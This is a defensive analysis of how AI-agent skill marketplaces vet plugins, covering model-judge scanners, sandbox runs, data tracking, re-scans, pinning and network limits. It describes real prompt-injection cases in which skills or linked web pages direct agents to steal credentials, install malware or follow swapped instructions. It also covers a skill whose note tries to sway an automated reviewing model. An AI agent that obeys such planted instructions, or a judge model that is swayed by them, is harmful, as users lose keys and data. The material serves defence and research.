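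Etteib and colleagues tested the detector on 141 skills, 21 of which contained planted instructions. The small model ranked the planted instruction among the top ten passages in 20 of the 21 skills, but the judge, given those ten passages, flagged only 12. It flagged none of the harmless skills. They attribute most misses to the judge clearing a passage that the small model had correctly picked out. They had set the threshold to avoid false positives, so a looser one might have caught more.

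The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh, using the top five passages of each. They also had the same judge read the full text of every skill. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills:

| Reviewers' decision | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious, with the harm disguised | 82 |
| Malicious, with the harm in plain view | 49 |
| Tools for security testing or attack | 80 |
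| False alarm | 27 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 121 |

The researchers report that 83 per cent of the flags were correct, excluding disputed skills and security tools. Confirmed malicious skills made up 36 per cent of everything the reviewers examined. The 121 disputed cases suggest that many flags on a marketplace would be hard to settle even after two people had read the whole skill.

The judge caught 68 of the 82 disguised skills when it examined only the selected passages and 37 when it read everything. Etteib and colleagues think that long, harmless documentation dilutes the warning signs. Both results overstate how well the judge detects disguised skills, because the 82 include only skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged. Their comparison with other scanners has a similar bias. In it, SkillSpector caught 13 of 65 malicious skills and the new detector caught 62.

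Thirty-five of the disguised skills were designed mainly to steal credentials, and 34 installed malware. One, presented as a secure backup for credentials, uploaded the user's private keys. Another, presented as a tool for preparing software for release, collected all project files that might hold a password or key and sent them to a destination described as shared team storage. A third, for stock analysis, routed the user's requests through a server that the attacker could watch.

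These cases expose a weakness in the coherence test, which doesn't consider who receives the data. A backup tool is supposed to copy files, and a release tool is supposed to package and upload them, so the summary matches the behaviour. A marketplace can have its judge list every destination separately and check whether the user chose it. A skill that sends credentials to an address fixed by its publisher should go to a reviewer, however good the explanation.

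Publishers also write messages to the language-model judge. One skill in VirusTotal's October study posed as a security-audit tool, and its file ended with a note assuring automated reviewers that it was safe. An ordinary skill has no reason to contain such a note, so a scanner should count it against the publisher. NVIDIA's instructions for SkillSpector's language model include protection against this kind of manipulation.

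Dividing the work between two models would be more robust. One would list the skill's actions, the data it uses and where the data goes, without judging whether any of this is justified. The other would compare that list with the publisher's description, without seeing the rest of the publisher's text. The package could still mislead the first model, but a persuasive explanation would have less influence on the verdict.

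Having the judge read each skill twice, once in selected passages and once in full, would also help. Of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, the judge found 50 only from the selected passages and 22 only from the full text. Scanning all 134,934 skills cost about $34 with selected passages and about $76 with the full text, so a marketplace could afford both. Having reviewers clear the additional false positives would cost more. The selected passages alone produced 20 of the 27 false positives, including some for skills that warned users about malware.

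A judge that examines one skill at a time will also miss links between skills. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills, 19 in all, that shared attacker-controlled web domains even though their publishers appeared unrelated. A marketplace can index every web address in its catalogue and alert a reviewer when an unfamiliar one appears under several new accounts.

### Harm that is not malware

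The last two of Unit 42's skills contained no malware. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the skill. It also told the agent always to use links that credited the publisher for referrals. The other was the skill that pooled users' cryptocurrency. Its operator planned to buy a token at the lowest price before passing any on to the agents, then sell once the price had risen.

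An antivirus engine has nothing to detect in an instruction to recommend one bank over another. VirusTotal's October study includes an even clearer case, a skill for looking up World Health Organization statistics that contained a hidden instruction to report a false malaria figure. The skill stole nothing and ran no harmful code, but it would have misled anyone who relied on the answer.

Antivirus companies faced a similar problem on personal computers and created a category for potentially unwanted applications, which are not malware but that many users would not want. Koc and colleagues compare some of ClawHub's blocked skills to this category. For agent plugins, the category needs rules about money and advice. A marketplace can require publishers to disclose commissions and have its judge look for undisclosed ones, including any referral links that the agent must use. An honest comparison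 service could keep its commissions as long as it told users about them.

Plugins that move money or give financial advice could go to a human reviewer, who would ask who profits if the agent follows the instructions. The adviser skill fetched its list from a domain that, according to Unit 42, other attacks had already used, so a reputation check on every address in the package could have flagged the skill before anyone considered its advice.

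## Running the package in a sandbox

A sandbox run tests a plugin by letting an agent use it in an isolated environment and recording what happens. The method is older than agents. Google's Bouncer ran Android apps in a simulated phone, and Pandey and colleagues point to a 2014 system that ran 48,332 browser extensions and a 2020 system that tested 30,801 voice-assistant apps by conversing with them.

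### What happens during a run

For the log-summarising skill whose script secretly sends the logs elsewhere, a run would work roughly like this:

1. The operator sets up an isolated environment that imitates a user's computer, with an agent and only this plugin installed.
2. The operator adds ordinary log files and some marker data, such as invented passwords and access keys that work nowhere and appear nowhere else.
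3. The operator gives the agent a task that should trigger the plugin, such as summarising yesterday's logs.
4. Monitoring software records the files the agent opens or changes, the programs it starts and its network connections.
5. A person or a language model compares this record with what the publisher promised.

If the logs or the marker data appear in traffic to an address the user never chose, the operator has direct evidence of a leak.

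A scanner that only reads a skill's files can't observe which instructions an agent will follow, or with what data. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a skill that tidies files and passes some of them on for review. Its instructions look like ordinary file management, and they do no harm in an empty folder. When the folder contains a file of saved logins, a run can show the agent selecting that file and sending it out. Lan and Xiao's tool therefore analyses each skill first, then prepares a task and planted files to suit it. On 100 skills, half of them malicious, it caught 88 per cent of the malicious ones and flagged 8 per cent of the harmless ones. The most accurate scanner that only read files caught 70 per cent and flagged 12 per cent. The malicious skills came from research benchmarks, so those in real marketplaces may be harder or easier to catch.

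A sandbox run can also capture content that a skill links to. In a sandbox with internet access, an agent that opened the outside page behind the TradingView skills Unit 42 described would have brought the page's harmful instructions into the run's record. Pandey and colleagues ran skills without open network access, which protects outsiders but also keeps out anything stored on the publisher's server. A sandbox that holds only marker data has no real data for a skill to steal, so an operator can allow connections, provided it limits outgoing traffic so that no skill can use the sandbox to attack someone else.

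The record also includes actions the agent takes regardless of the skill being tested. Pandey and colleagues repeated a small group of tests with a control run, and in every control run the agent used the command line and read the computer's settings, so those two actions were not evidence about the skills. Without a control, an operator may blame a publisher for something the agent does anyway.

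### Narrowing 98,380 skills to 157

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version of the study that put the malicious share at 0.16 per cent. The researchers used pattern rules and a language model to search 98,380 skills for 14 kinds of suspicious behaviour, then ran only the 4,287 suspects (4.4 per cent). They planted fake access keys in an isolated environment for each suspect. They started each skill three to five times through its documented entry points, using inputs written by a language model, and stopped after 60 seconds.

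In these runs, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending a planted key to an outside address. Two researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 157 as malicious, which the catalogues have since removed. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing defences. About four in five of the skills flagged by the runs were therefore not confirmed as malicious. Like static analysis, running a skill shows what it does but not whether the user wanted it to do that.

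Liu and colleagues also report that 99.6 per cent of their pipeline's alarms were correct in a separate test on 300 skills. They took the malicious half from their own confirmed cases and the harmless half from skills that the first stage had not flagged. The test therefore mostly repeats the pipeline's earlier decisions, so an operator planning for reviewers should use the figure of 157 out of 762 instead.

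A single actor published 85 brand-imitating skills, 54.1 per cent of the total. All 85 contained the same 26 lines of text, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials, while they installed software from the attacker's server. Comparing submissions with one another would have caught them without the need to run any.

In 115 of the 157 skills (73 per cent), the researchers found behaviour that nobody could have inferred from the public description, most often a connection to an undocumented address. They also sorted the skills into three levels of sophistication. None of the 25 basic skills had undisclosed features, compared with 86 per cent of the 122 intermediate ones and all ten advanced ones. The basic and advanced figures follow from the definitions, because any undisclosed feature ruled out the basic level and the advanced level required at least one. The overall figure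 is more useful because it suggests that comparing behaviour with the description would expose most of these skills but leave about a quarter to other checks.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, worked in the same order on 66,157 skills from ClawHub. A scanner that reads instructions and code together picked the candidates, and sandbox runs and manual checks helped confirm 627 (0.95 per cent) as malicious. That is about three times the share that ClawHub's own judge rated malicious in May, although the sets of skills and the definitions of "malicious" may differ.

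### Following marked data

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that disguised versions of known malicious skills got past most scanners that read files. It also describes a detector that classifies a skill by its effects.

When anything in the sandbox tries to read a sensitive file, the detector supplies a unique marker instead of the real contents. It then monitors the operating system. If a program reads a marked file, the detector marks every file that program later writes, so it can follow the data even after a script converts it into another form. This method cannot trace data inside the agent's language model. But the agent has seen only the marker, so if the marker appears in something the agent writes, the information came from the sensitive file.

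The detector flags a skill if marked data reaches an address outside an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs programs from untrusted sources. It also treats any instruction file that a skill creates during the run as part of the skill, and has the agent follow it. When the researchers switched this feature off, average detection on their benchmark fell from 96.7 to 74.7 per cent.

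The benchmark consisted of 150 malicious skills built for research, each in its original form and two disguised forms. The 2 per cent false-positive rate comes from three false alarms on 150 harmless cases, which were 50 skills in the same three forms. That is too few cases to distinguish a 2 per cent rate from a 5 per cent rate.

Tracking the data mainly benefited honest publishers. Without it, the detection rate barely changed, at 95.8 per cent, but the false positive rate rose to 16 per cent. A backup tool and a package that steals data may both open a private file and use the network, and without tracking, the detector could not check whether the file's contents had been sent anywhere.

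On 622 real malicious skills from a public collection, the detector caught 87.3 per cent, averaged over the same three forms. Ji and colleagues did not test it on real harmless skills from a marketplace. They also left out 81 malicious skills whose harm they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. A marketplace has to vet such skills too, and if the detector missed all 81, its detection rate would fall to about 77 per cent. The reliance on Linux matters for ClawHub, where ClawHavoc and later malicious skills targeted Macs, because a Linux sandbox may record the download of a Mac program but cannot run it.

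### Combining reading and running

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much running a skill adds to reading it. They collected 700 skills, used 560 to develop their system and kept 140, including 80 malicious ones, for the final test.

Their system has three layers. A static analysis layer searches the files with 58,674 rules. In the sandbox layer, Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill for up to five minutes, under orders to skip anything dangerous and write down what it skipped and why. In the third layer, several language-model agents gather the evidence, look up known attack techniques and reach a verdict. The researchers varied the evidence available to this last layer:

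| Evidence available | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's own text and code | 54 | 21 |
| The same, plus static analysis | 28 | 3 |
| The same, plus the sandbox run | 63 | 5 |
| All of them | 68 | 5 |

Static analysis cleared most of the harmless skills but also let 52 malicious ones through. Running the skills in a sandbox cleared more of the harmless skills and caught more of the malicious ones. Adding static analysis to the sandbox run caught five more malicious skills without adding false positives. Cisco's scanner, with a small language model switched on, also caught 68 malicious skills but flagged 40 harmless ones. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that their system used a much larger model, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from running the skills.

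One of the five false positives was a research tool whose instructions included a vendor's installation command and whose code sent an access key to the service the key belonged to. The sandbox layer scored the tool below the malware threshold, but the last layer flagged it as malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100. Maintainers of the 163-skill science library had documented the same kind of mistake. When the last layer flags a plugin that passed the sandbox, the marketplace can send it to a reviewer instead of blocking it.

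The system flagged five of the 60 harmless skills, a false-positive rate of 8 per cent. With malware as rare as it was on ClawHub in May, only about 3 per cent of the skills it flagged would be malicious. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once, so they do not know how much the results would vary between runs, and they did not test publishers who adapt to the system.

### What a run misses

A sandbox run records only what happens during the test, so it can miss harmful instructions that depend on a trigger the test does not provide. When Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of their unconfirmed suspects, 93.2 per cent contained triggers that the 60-second runs had not set off. They call these skills dormant malware in one part of the paper, but did not add them to their estimate of missed attacks. If every such suspect were malicious, the malicious share would be about 4 per cent instead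 of 0.16. The true share is probably much lower than that, since a trigger can also start something harmless.

Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of their 6,309 skills, whether or not they looked suspicious. Half of the skills could use the command line, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so. Reading the skills flagged 303 as threats and running them flagged 44, with only 11 flagged by both methods. Some of the 33 flagged only by running are probably false positives. An operator who replaced reading with running would have lost most of the flags.

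Operators can test a package with more than one task and over more than one session, since some of the attacks that Liu and colleagues missed took effect only in a later session. They can also compare the record of what ran with the contents of the package. If a plugin includes a script that never ran, or instructions that the agent never reached, the marketplace should treat that part as untested and send it to a reviewer.

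Results also depend on the test agent. Most of the real malicious skills that Ji and colleagues missed got through because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out. A user's agent, running a different model, might have done so. Operators should therefore test with the most compliant agent their users are likely to use, and should never count a refusal as a pass. Lan and Xiao label a skill as malicious if the run exposes harmful behaviour, even when the agent refuses to complete it, and label incomplete or inconclusive runs "uncertain". Ji and colleagues missed other malicious skills because the sandbox lacked an account or server the skill needed. Lan and Xiao reduce this problem with stand-ins for outside applications, which record what the skill tries to do.

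Testing one plugin at a time also misses harm that requires several plugins. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) shows that skills can each pass a scanner and still do harm together. This can happen even without a dishonest publisher. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes a user who installs one skill that can only read files and another that can only use the network, which gives the agent both abilities. ClawHub's catalogue in May contained almost 2.3 billion possible pairs of skills, far too many to test. The agent's own software is better placed to check combinations because it can identify the plugins the user already has.

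### What it costs to run a whole catalogue

Ji and colleagues report an average of 14,100 tokens, the units in which companies price language models, and 153 seconds per skill. The table applies those averages to the catalogue sizes that Zhao and colleagues cite. The calculations use one run per skill, $5 per million tokens, 10 cents an hour for each sandbox, a false-positive rate of 2 per cent and five minutes to review each false positive. The prices and the review time are illustrative.

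| Catalogue | Skills | Sandbox hours | Cost of runs | Hours spent reviewing false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 67,453 | 2,900 | $5,000 | 110 |
| skills.sh | 963,000 | 41,000 | $72,000 | 1,600 |
| SkillsMP | 2.27 million | 96,000 | $170,000 | 3,800 |

Each run costs about 7.5 cents, more than a hundred times what Etteib and colleagues paid to have a model read a skill. With 100 sandboxes running at once, ClawHub could run its whole catalogue in 29 hours. Running three tasks per skill, each with its own control run, would raise the cost to about $30,000. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, sorting out the false positives from a single pass would cost about $5,600, slightly more than the runs themselves.

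Running new submissions costs less. A marketplace that receives 3,000 a day would spend about $225 a day on runs and keep six sandboxes busy continuously. At the 8 per cent false-positive rate that Truong-Le and colleagues measured, its reviewers would need a total of 21 hours a day to clear false positives, compared with five hours at 2 per cent.

Running only suspicious plugins, as Liu and colleagues did, would cut the daily bill to about $10 but would miss any malicious plugin that looks harmless before it runs. A marketplace of ClawHub's size would do better to run every new submission once and save the extra tasks and longer sessions for plugins that handle passwords or money or that another scanner has flagged.

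## Checking what changes after approval

The checks described so far examine a plugin at one moment, usually before the marketplace lists it. Users may run the plugin months later, when it may behave differently. A post-approval change is any difference between what the marketplace reviewed and what later runs. Apple has had to deal with such changes in phone apps that publishers altered after review, and Amazon in voice apps whose answers came from a publisher's server.

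Suppose the log-summarising skill is harmless when ClawHub approves it, and its instructions tell the agent to follow a setup guide on the publisher's website. If the publisher later rewrites the guide, the agent will follow the new text even though no file in the package has changed. The publisher could instead release a second version of the skill with a script that sends the logs elsewhere. This changes the package's files, so the marketplace can check them if the new version has to go through it.

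Publishers on ClawHub have to submit changes to a skill, because ClawHub stores a copy of every skill and distributes that copy. Holzbauer and colleagues explain that skills.sh instead lists skills that sit in GitHub repositories, and its installer downloads them from there. A publisher listed on skills.sh can therefore change a skill by editing the repository, without submitting anything.

### A ClawHub campaign moves its malware to a website

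OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes a campaign of more than 40 skills from early February 2026. It lists 40 of them, 37 from one account and three from another. The skills posed as connections to services such as Telegram, Jira and Google Drive, and each told users to first install "OpenClawCLI", supposedly OpenClaw's official command-line program, from a website. The site looked professional, but its installation instructions delivered malware.

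Earlier malicious skills had put the harmful command in SKILL.md, where a scanner could look for it. The later ones contained only what looked like an ordinary prerequisite. OpenSourceMalware reports that they passed the VirusTotal scan that ClawHub had just introduced, because the malware was elsewhere. Trend Micro analysed skills that OpenSourceMalware had reported and found a variant of Atomic Stealer that also took files from victims' desktops and download folders.

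ClawHub could have caught the campaign without reading the website. The skills claimed to need OpenClaw's own software, and OpenClaw knows where it publishes its software. ClawHub could hold any skill that sends users elsewhere for an OpenClaw program, and the rule would affect hardly any honest publishers. Comparing submissions would also have worked, since all 37 skills from the main account had the same prerequisite and five of them were called "coding-agent" with different random endings.

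### What the timing proves

OpenSourceMalware concluded that the attackers had moved their malware to get past the scan. It had traced 386 skills published between 31 January and 2 February to one server, and the best evidence for its conclusion is that the fake website's instructions fetched malware from the same server. Whoever ran or rented that server put the command in the skill file at the start of the month and on a website about a week later, just as ClawHub began scanning.

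But the order of events is not entirely clear, partly because OpenSourceMalware does not date the 40 submissions. Its screenshot of the fake website is from 7 February, the day OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal partnership, so the attackers may have built the site before they knew about the scan. Vercel, which hosted the site, had taken it offline by 9 February.

According to Unit 42, some skills in the first wave already used this method. They sent Mac users through public text-sharing pages, which let the attackers replace the malware without editing the published skill. The attackers also had reasons to change their approach whether or not ClawHub scanned anything, since Koi had publicly described the first wave on 1 February and one website is easier to maintain than 40 skill files.

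The case shows that attackers used a method the scan could not detect at about the time scanning began. It does not prove that the scan caused the change, or show how many other attackers gave up because of it. ClawHub could come much closer to an answer because it knows when each skill arrived. If the share of malicious skills that relied on outside pages rose sharply in the days after 7 February, but not in the days after Koi's report, the scan would be the more likely cause.

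The method was still working in May, when two TradingView skills that relied on an outside page got past ClawHub's audit.

### AIR's test skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment that kept the harmful content outside the approved package. AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage, which was advertised as designing a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill instructed the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link. AIR owned the linked domain, which at first led to Google's documentation.

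The Hacker News reports that every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those built into skills.sh. AIR got the skill into a popular GitHub collection, which lent it the collection's reputation, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page the skill linked to with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. From these messages, AIR counted about 26,000 agents reached, some of them on corporate accounts.

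Outsiders could check parts of this. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found the request to add the skill, the review and the skill file on GitHub, where the file was still online on 23 September. He found no malicious line in the file. An honest author might have written each instruction for a new and fast-changing tool, and only the address was wrong. The Hacker News adds that the scanners AIR named do examine only the submitted package, and that others had demonstrated the same blind spot. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

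Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the 26,000 agents, the corporate accounts or AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR ended the report by promoting the managed skills marketplace it was launching, so it had a reason to make the number look large. The weakness would exist even if the true figure were a few hundred.

The GitHub collection's maintainers reviewed the skill before accepting it, so human review failed here too. Hoppe argues that people who did not already know where Google hosts Stitch had no chance of noticing. A marketplace can keep a list of well-known products' official domains for its reviewers, and hold any skill that takes a product's installation instructions from another domain. The list would need regular upkeep, and honest publishers would have to explain links to good independent tutorials.

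### Links that go bad without the publisher

Linked content can also change without the publisher's knowledge. Authors often put invented web addresses in their documentation as examples, and strangers can register those domains. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found such domains in 359,000 GitHub files and 349 agent skills. The domains sent some Mac users to scams and hid this from other visitors.

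An agent has little reason to open an address that is plainly an example, so the danger to users of those 349 skills may be small. The problem is also easy to fix, because Internet standards reserve a few domains, such as example.com, for documentation, and a marketplace can ask publishers to use only those in examples. The concealment matters more for vetting. A scanner that visits a linked page from a Linux server may receive a different page from the one a Mac user gets, so even a marketplace that checks links can be wrong about what they contain.

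### An MCP server that turned malicious

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In 2025 a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, which let agents send email through Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer's server. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. Koi discovered the change and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

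Postmark confirmed it had nothing to do with the package and described the fifteen harmless versions as a way of building trust. Koi was less sure of the motive and thought the developer might have started honestly and changed his mind. The marketplace does not need to know which is true, because the change in the software is the same in both cases. An identity check would not have helped, because the developer published under his real name and had a record of legitimate projects.

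The harm is hard to estimate. Koi guessed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and from that estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at about 1,643. If that is right, the package had 1,500 downloads a week for little more than a week, and Koi's estimate of its active users is probably too high.

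Koi's scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed. A scanner that reads only the new version would find little that looks suspicious, since an email tool is supposed to send email, but the new recipient stands out in a comparison with version 1.0.15. A marketplace can do the same by recording what each version does, including the addresses it contacts and the data it handles, and sending any update that adds to that list to a reviewer. Honest publishers would wait for review when they add a feature, but not when they only fix spelling or improve instructions.

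### Skills cloned first and altered later

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a longer operation on skills.sh in the summer of 2026. On 2 July someone created a GitHub organisation with almost the same name as Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code into it, including its skills. By 5 July skills.sh was showing installs of the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals.

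On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions to the skills, in a secondary document that the agent would open only when someone needed to install or start Paperclip. An agent that followed the instructions ran a program that searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, package-registry tokens and other secrets. That day the skills were eighth on skills.sh's trending list, and six of them had 46,600 installs combined.

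Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August while running a large batch in sandboxes for a conference talk. By then the family had more than 1.7 million recorded installs. That is not a count of victims, because one user can install several skills from the family, or the same skill several times, and some installs predate the malicious change. Vercel, which also runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but the copies on users' computers remained.

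These skills would probably have passed the comparison with GitHub projects that Holzbauer and colleagues proposed, because the project around them was a copy of the genuine one. The researchers acknowledge that a careful attacker could build a convincing repository. A marketplace could have exposed the clone only by comparing it with the original and investigating why a new account was publishing someone else's project.

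TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers were holding for later. A scanner will pass an empty package because it has nothing to detect. Banning empty packages would be harsh on honest publishers, who reserve names too. Marketplaces need only treat the first real content under a reserved name as a new submission, with no credit for the time the name has existed.

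### New owners and stolen accounts

A trusted plugin can also turn malicious when someone else gains control of it. On npm, this happened to event-stream after a handover and to hundreds of packages after account takeovers. A marketplace that trusts established publishers also trusts whoever takes over their plugins or accounts.

Marketplaces that point to GitHub have another weakness. If a publisher renames or abandons a GitHub account, a stranger may be able to take the old name and publish under the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories open to this kind of takeover. Skills.sh listed 77 and another catalogue, SkillsDirectory, listed 44. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars, so the true number is probably higher. They registered the old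 account names themselves to keep attackers out.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports much larger figures for hijacking through repositories, with 925 skills and 134,000 agents affected. These are AIR's own numbers, and AIR sells a product that addresses the problem.

ClawHub avoids this risk because it distributes its own copies. A marketplace that prefers to link can record the permanent number that GitHub assigns to each repository and refuse to install if the number changes, since a stranger who recreates a repository under the old name gets a new one. This check causes honest publishers almost no trouble unless they delete a repository and start again. It does not help when an attacker breaks into the original account, because the number stays the same.

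When a plugin changes owners, a marketplace can treat the new owner's first release as a new submission and tell existing users about the change before they update. Volunteers often hand projects to one another, and a slow review would make that harder, so the marketplace could keep the last approved version available during the review.

### How the defences compare

The table gives the likely effect of five defences on the four cases above. These are inferences from how each attack worked, because nobody has tested the defences on those cases.

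| Defence | Website lures on ClawHub | AIR's test skill | postmark-mcp | Paperclip clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily re-scan of the package | Only after someone reports the website | No | If the scanner notices the added line | If the scanner reads every file |
| Fixed versions | No | No | Protects users who stay on earlier versions | Protects users who installed before 11 July |
| 14-day wait before updates spread | No, the skills were new | No, the package did not change | Yes | No |
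| Stored copies of linked instructions | If the marketplace scans the copy | Yes | No | No, the skills' own files changed |
| Network limits while the plugin runs | Only if the agent does the installing | Only if a reviewer rejects the address | No | Yes |

No single row covers all four cases, and the two that involve outside pages need different defences from the two that involve new versions.

### Re-scanning

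OpenClaw designed its daily re-scans to catch skills that turn malicious after approval, but if only a linked web page has changed, the re-scan covers the same files as before. It can still help, because antivirus engines and reputation records improve, and a scanner may now recognise a file or address that it did not know last week.

Re-scanning can also hurt honest publishers if the scanner is inconsistent. Suppose a language-model judge wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless skills, and its mistakes vary at random from day to day. One scan of ClawHub's May catalogue would flag about 67 harmless skills, and 30 daily scans would flag almost 2,000 at least once. The true number would be lower because a real judge would repeat more of its mistakes, but publishers who have changed nothing should not have to worry about being flagged the next day. A marketplace can avoid most of these false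 alarms by checking unchanged files daily only against new signatures and reputation records, and running the judge again only after a change to the files, the links or the judge.

### Fixed versions

A user or employer who pins a plugin to the version they approved keeps running that version until they choose another. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that publishers also pin any outside software their scripts depend on. Users who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 or earlier kept a tool that worked as promised.

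Pinning a plugin to a reviewed version helps only if the agent installing it enforces the pin. In September 2026, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could all install an altered plugin even though the marketplace had pinned the version. Marketplaces cannot fully correct this, so users have to update their agents. Agent developers can close the gap by checking that the downloaded files match the fingerprint of the reviewed version.

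The marketplace also has to keep the approved version available. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to collect skills from the catalogues, 21,800 listed skills were no longer in the repositories the listings pointed to. They recommend snapshots that nobody can alter, which would also let users return to an old version after a bad update.

When people copy skills, honest publishers' corrections reach fewer users. *Skill Constellations* (2026), a study of how skills spread on GitHub, found that copies do not update when their sources do, so a user with a copied skill keeps its mistakes until they update it themselves. Copies can preserve malware in the same way. In February OpenSourceMalware complained that skills OpenClaw had deleted from ClawHub were still in its public backup on GitHub, which many people copied. *Skill Constellations* recommends that platforms distribute a reference to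 a specific version instead of loose copies. The marketplace can then warn everyone who uses that version if it turns out to be harmful.

Reviewing each new version is manageable. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most software-engineering skills on ClawHub never received an update. Only 12 had more than 20 versions, and the most frequently updated had 72. At five minutes per version, reviewing all 72 would take six hours. Some long release histories consisted of repeated releases with no real changes, which a file comparison would clear without a reviewer.

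### Waiting periods

A waiting period delays a new version for some days so that scanners and researchers can examine it before most users receive it. Its value depends on how quickly someone finds any problem. The attacker behind the Paperclip clones also published two malicious packages on PyPI, which are a useful comparison.

| Harmful release | Released | Time until discovery | Would a 7-day wait have helped? | Would a 14-day wait have helped? |
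|---|---|---|---|---|
| browser-use-headless (PyPI) | 13 July 2026 | Under two hours | Yes | Yes |
| paperclip-ai (PyPI) | 20 July 2026 | Within an hour | Yes | Yes |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 (npm) | 17 September 2025 | Eight days | No | Yes |
| Paperclip clones (skills.sh) | 11 July 2026 | Three weeks | No | No |

The eight-day figure for postmark-mcp covers the time from the release date reported by ThaiCERT to 25 September, when Koi published its report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Koi must have noticed the change somewhat earlier.

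Kamil Mańkowski, an independent researcher, reported both PyPI packages, and Amazon's security scanner also reported the first. Even a one-day wait would have protected users from both. Nobody reported the skills on skills.sh until Zenity ran them, so a two-week wait would only have delayed the harm until late July. It might also have delayed the discovery, if fewer installs had made the skills less conspicuous. A marketplace that introduces a waiting period therefore has to use that time to check the new version, for example by running it in a sandbox over several sessions.

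Delaying updates from honest publishers leaves users with broken releases and unpatched security flaws for longer. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that most changes to skills refine or complete them, while security maintenance remains underdeveloped, so most updates could wait a week without much harm. Urgent security fixes need a faster route, but a human should still review them, because an attacker can also call an update urgent.

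A delay of a few days could apply to new skills too. *Skill Constellations* found that a new skill takes weeks to reach most of the people who adopt it, so the delay would affect a small share of them. The Paperclip clones spread faster, at least according to skills.sh's counters.

### Linked instructions

The strictest rule would ban skills from telling an agent to follow instructions on an outside page. It would have stopped both the website lures and AIR's test skill, but it would also affect many honest publishers. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million total installs, that drew instructions from unverified outside sources. AIR sells a filter for such add-ons, and most of the ones it counted are probably harmless. Many publishers link to a product's official documentation because it is more accurate than anything they could write themselves,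 and a ban would push them to paste in text that soon goes out of date.

A marketplace can instead copy each linked instruction page when it reviews the skill, scan the copy, and have the agent read it. AIR's replacement page would then have reached nobody. This also deals with websites that show different pages to different visitors, because the agent reads exactly what the marketplace scanned. If the page tells the agent to download a program, the marketplace also needs a fingerprint of the program, or the publisher can change the program instead.

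Publishers would have to ask for a new copy whenever the documentation changes, and some website owners may object to the copying. The marketplace could reduce the work by regularly comparing the live page with the stored copy. Dates, advertisements and menus change often, so it should compare only the instructions.

Stored copies do not suit plugins that need live information, such as a weather forecast or a share price. An agent using one of these plugins should treat whatever it fetches as data and ignore any instructions in it, but language models do not reliably tell the two apart. A publisher can also do harm with data alone, as with the product list behind the financial adviser skill that Unit 42 found.

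### Network limits

Limits on network access apply when the plugin runs, so they work no matter when the harmful content arrived. The publisher lists the addresses the plugin needs, the marketplace reviews the list, and the agent's software blocks connections to any others. In the Paperclip case, the stolen credentials went to a look-alike domain that an accurate list would not have included. Unit 42 recommends that organisations compare a skill's outside connections with its documentation and treat any difference as a warning sign.

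For most honest publishers the list of addresses would be short, and many skills that contain only prose would need none. Listing addresses is a burden for tools that research the open web, because they cannot name their destinations in advance. These tools could have open access for reading but no access to the user's credentials or private files. A publisher whose service moves to a new address would also need approval before the plugin works again.

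Reviewing the publisher's list matters as much as the blocking. AIR's skill openly named the domain that AIR controlled, so a system that accepted the list without reviewing it would have let the agent fetch the replacement page.

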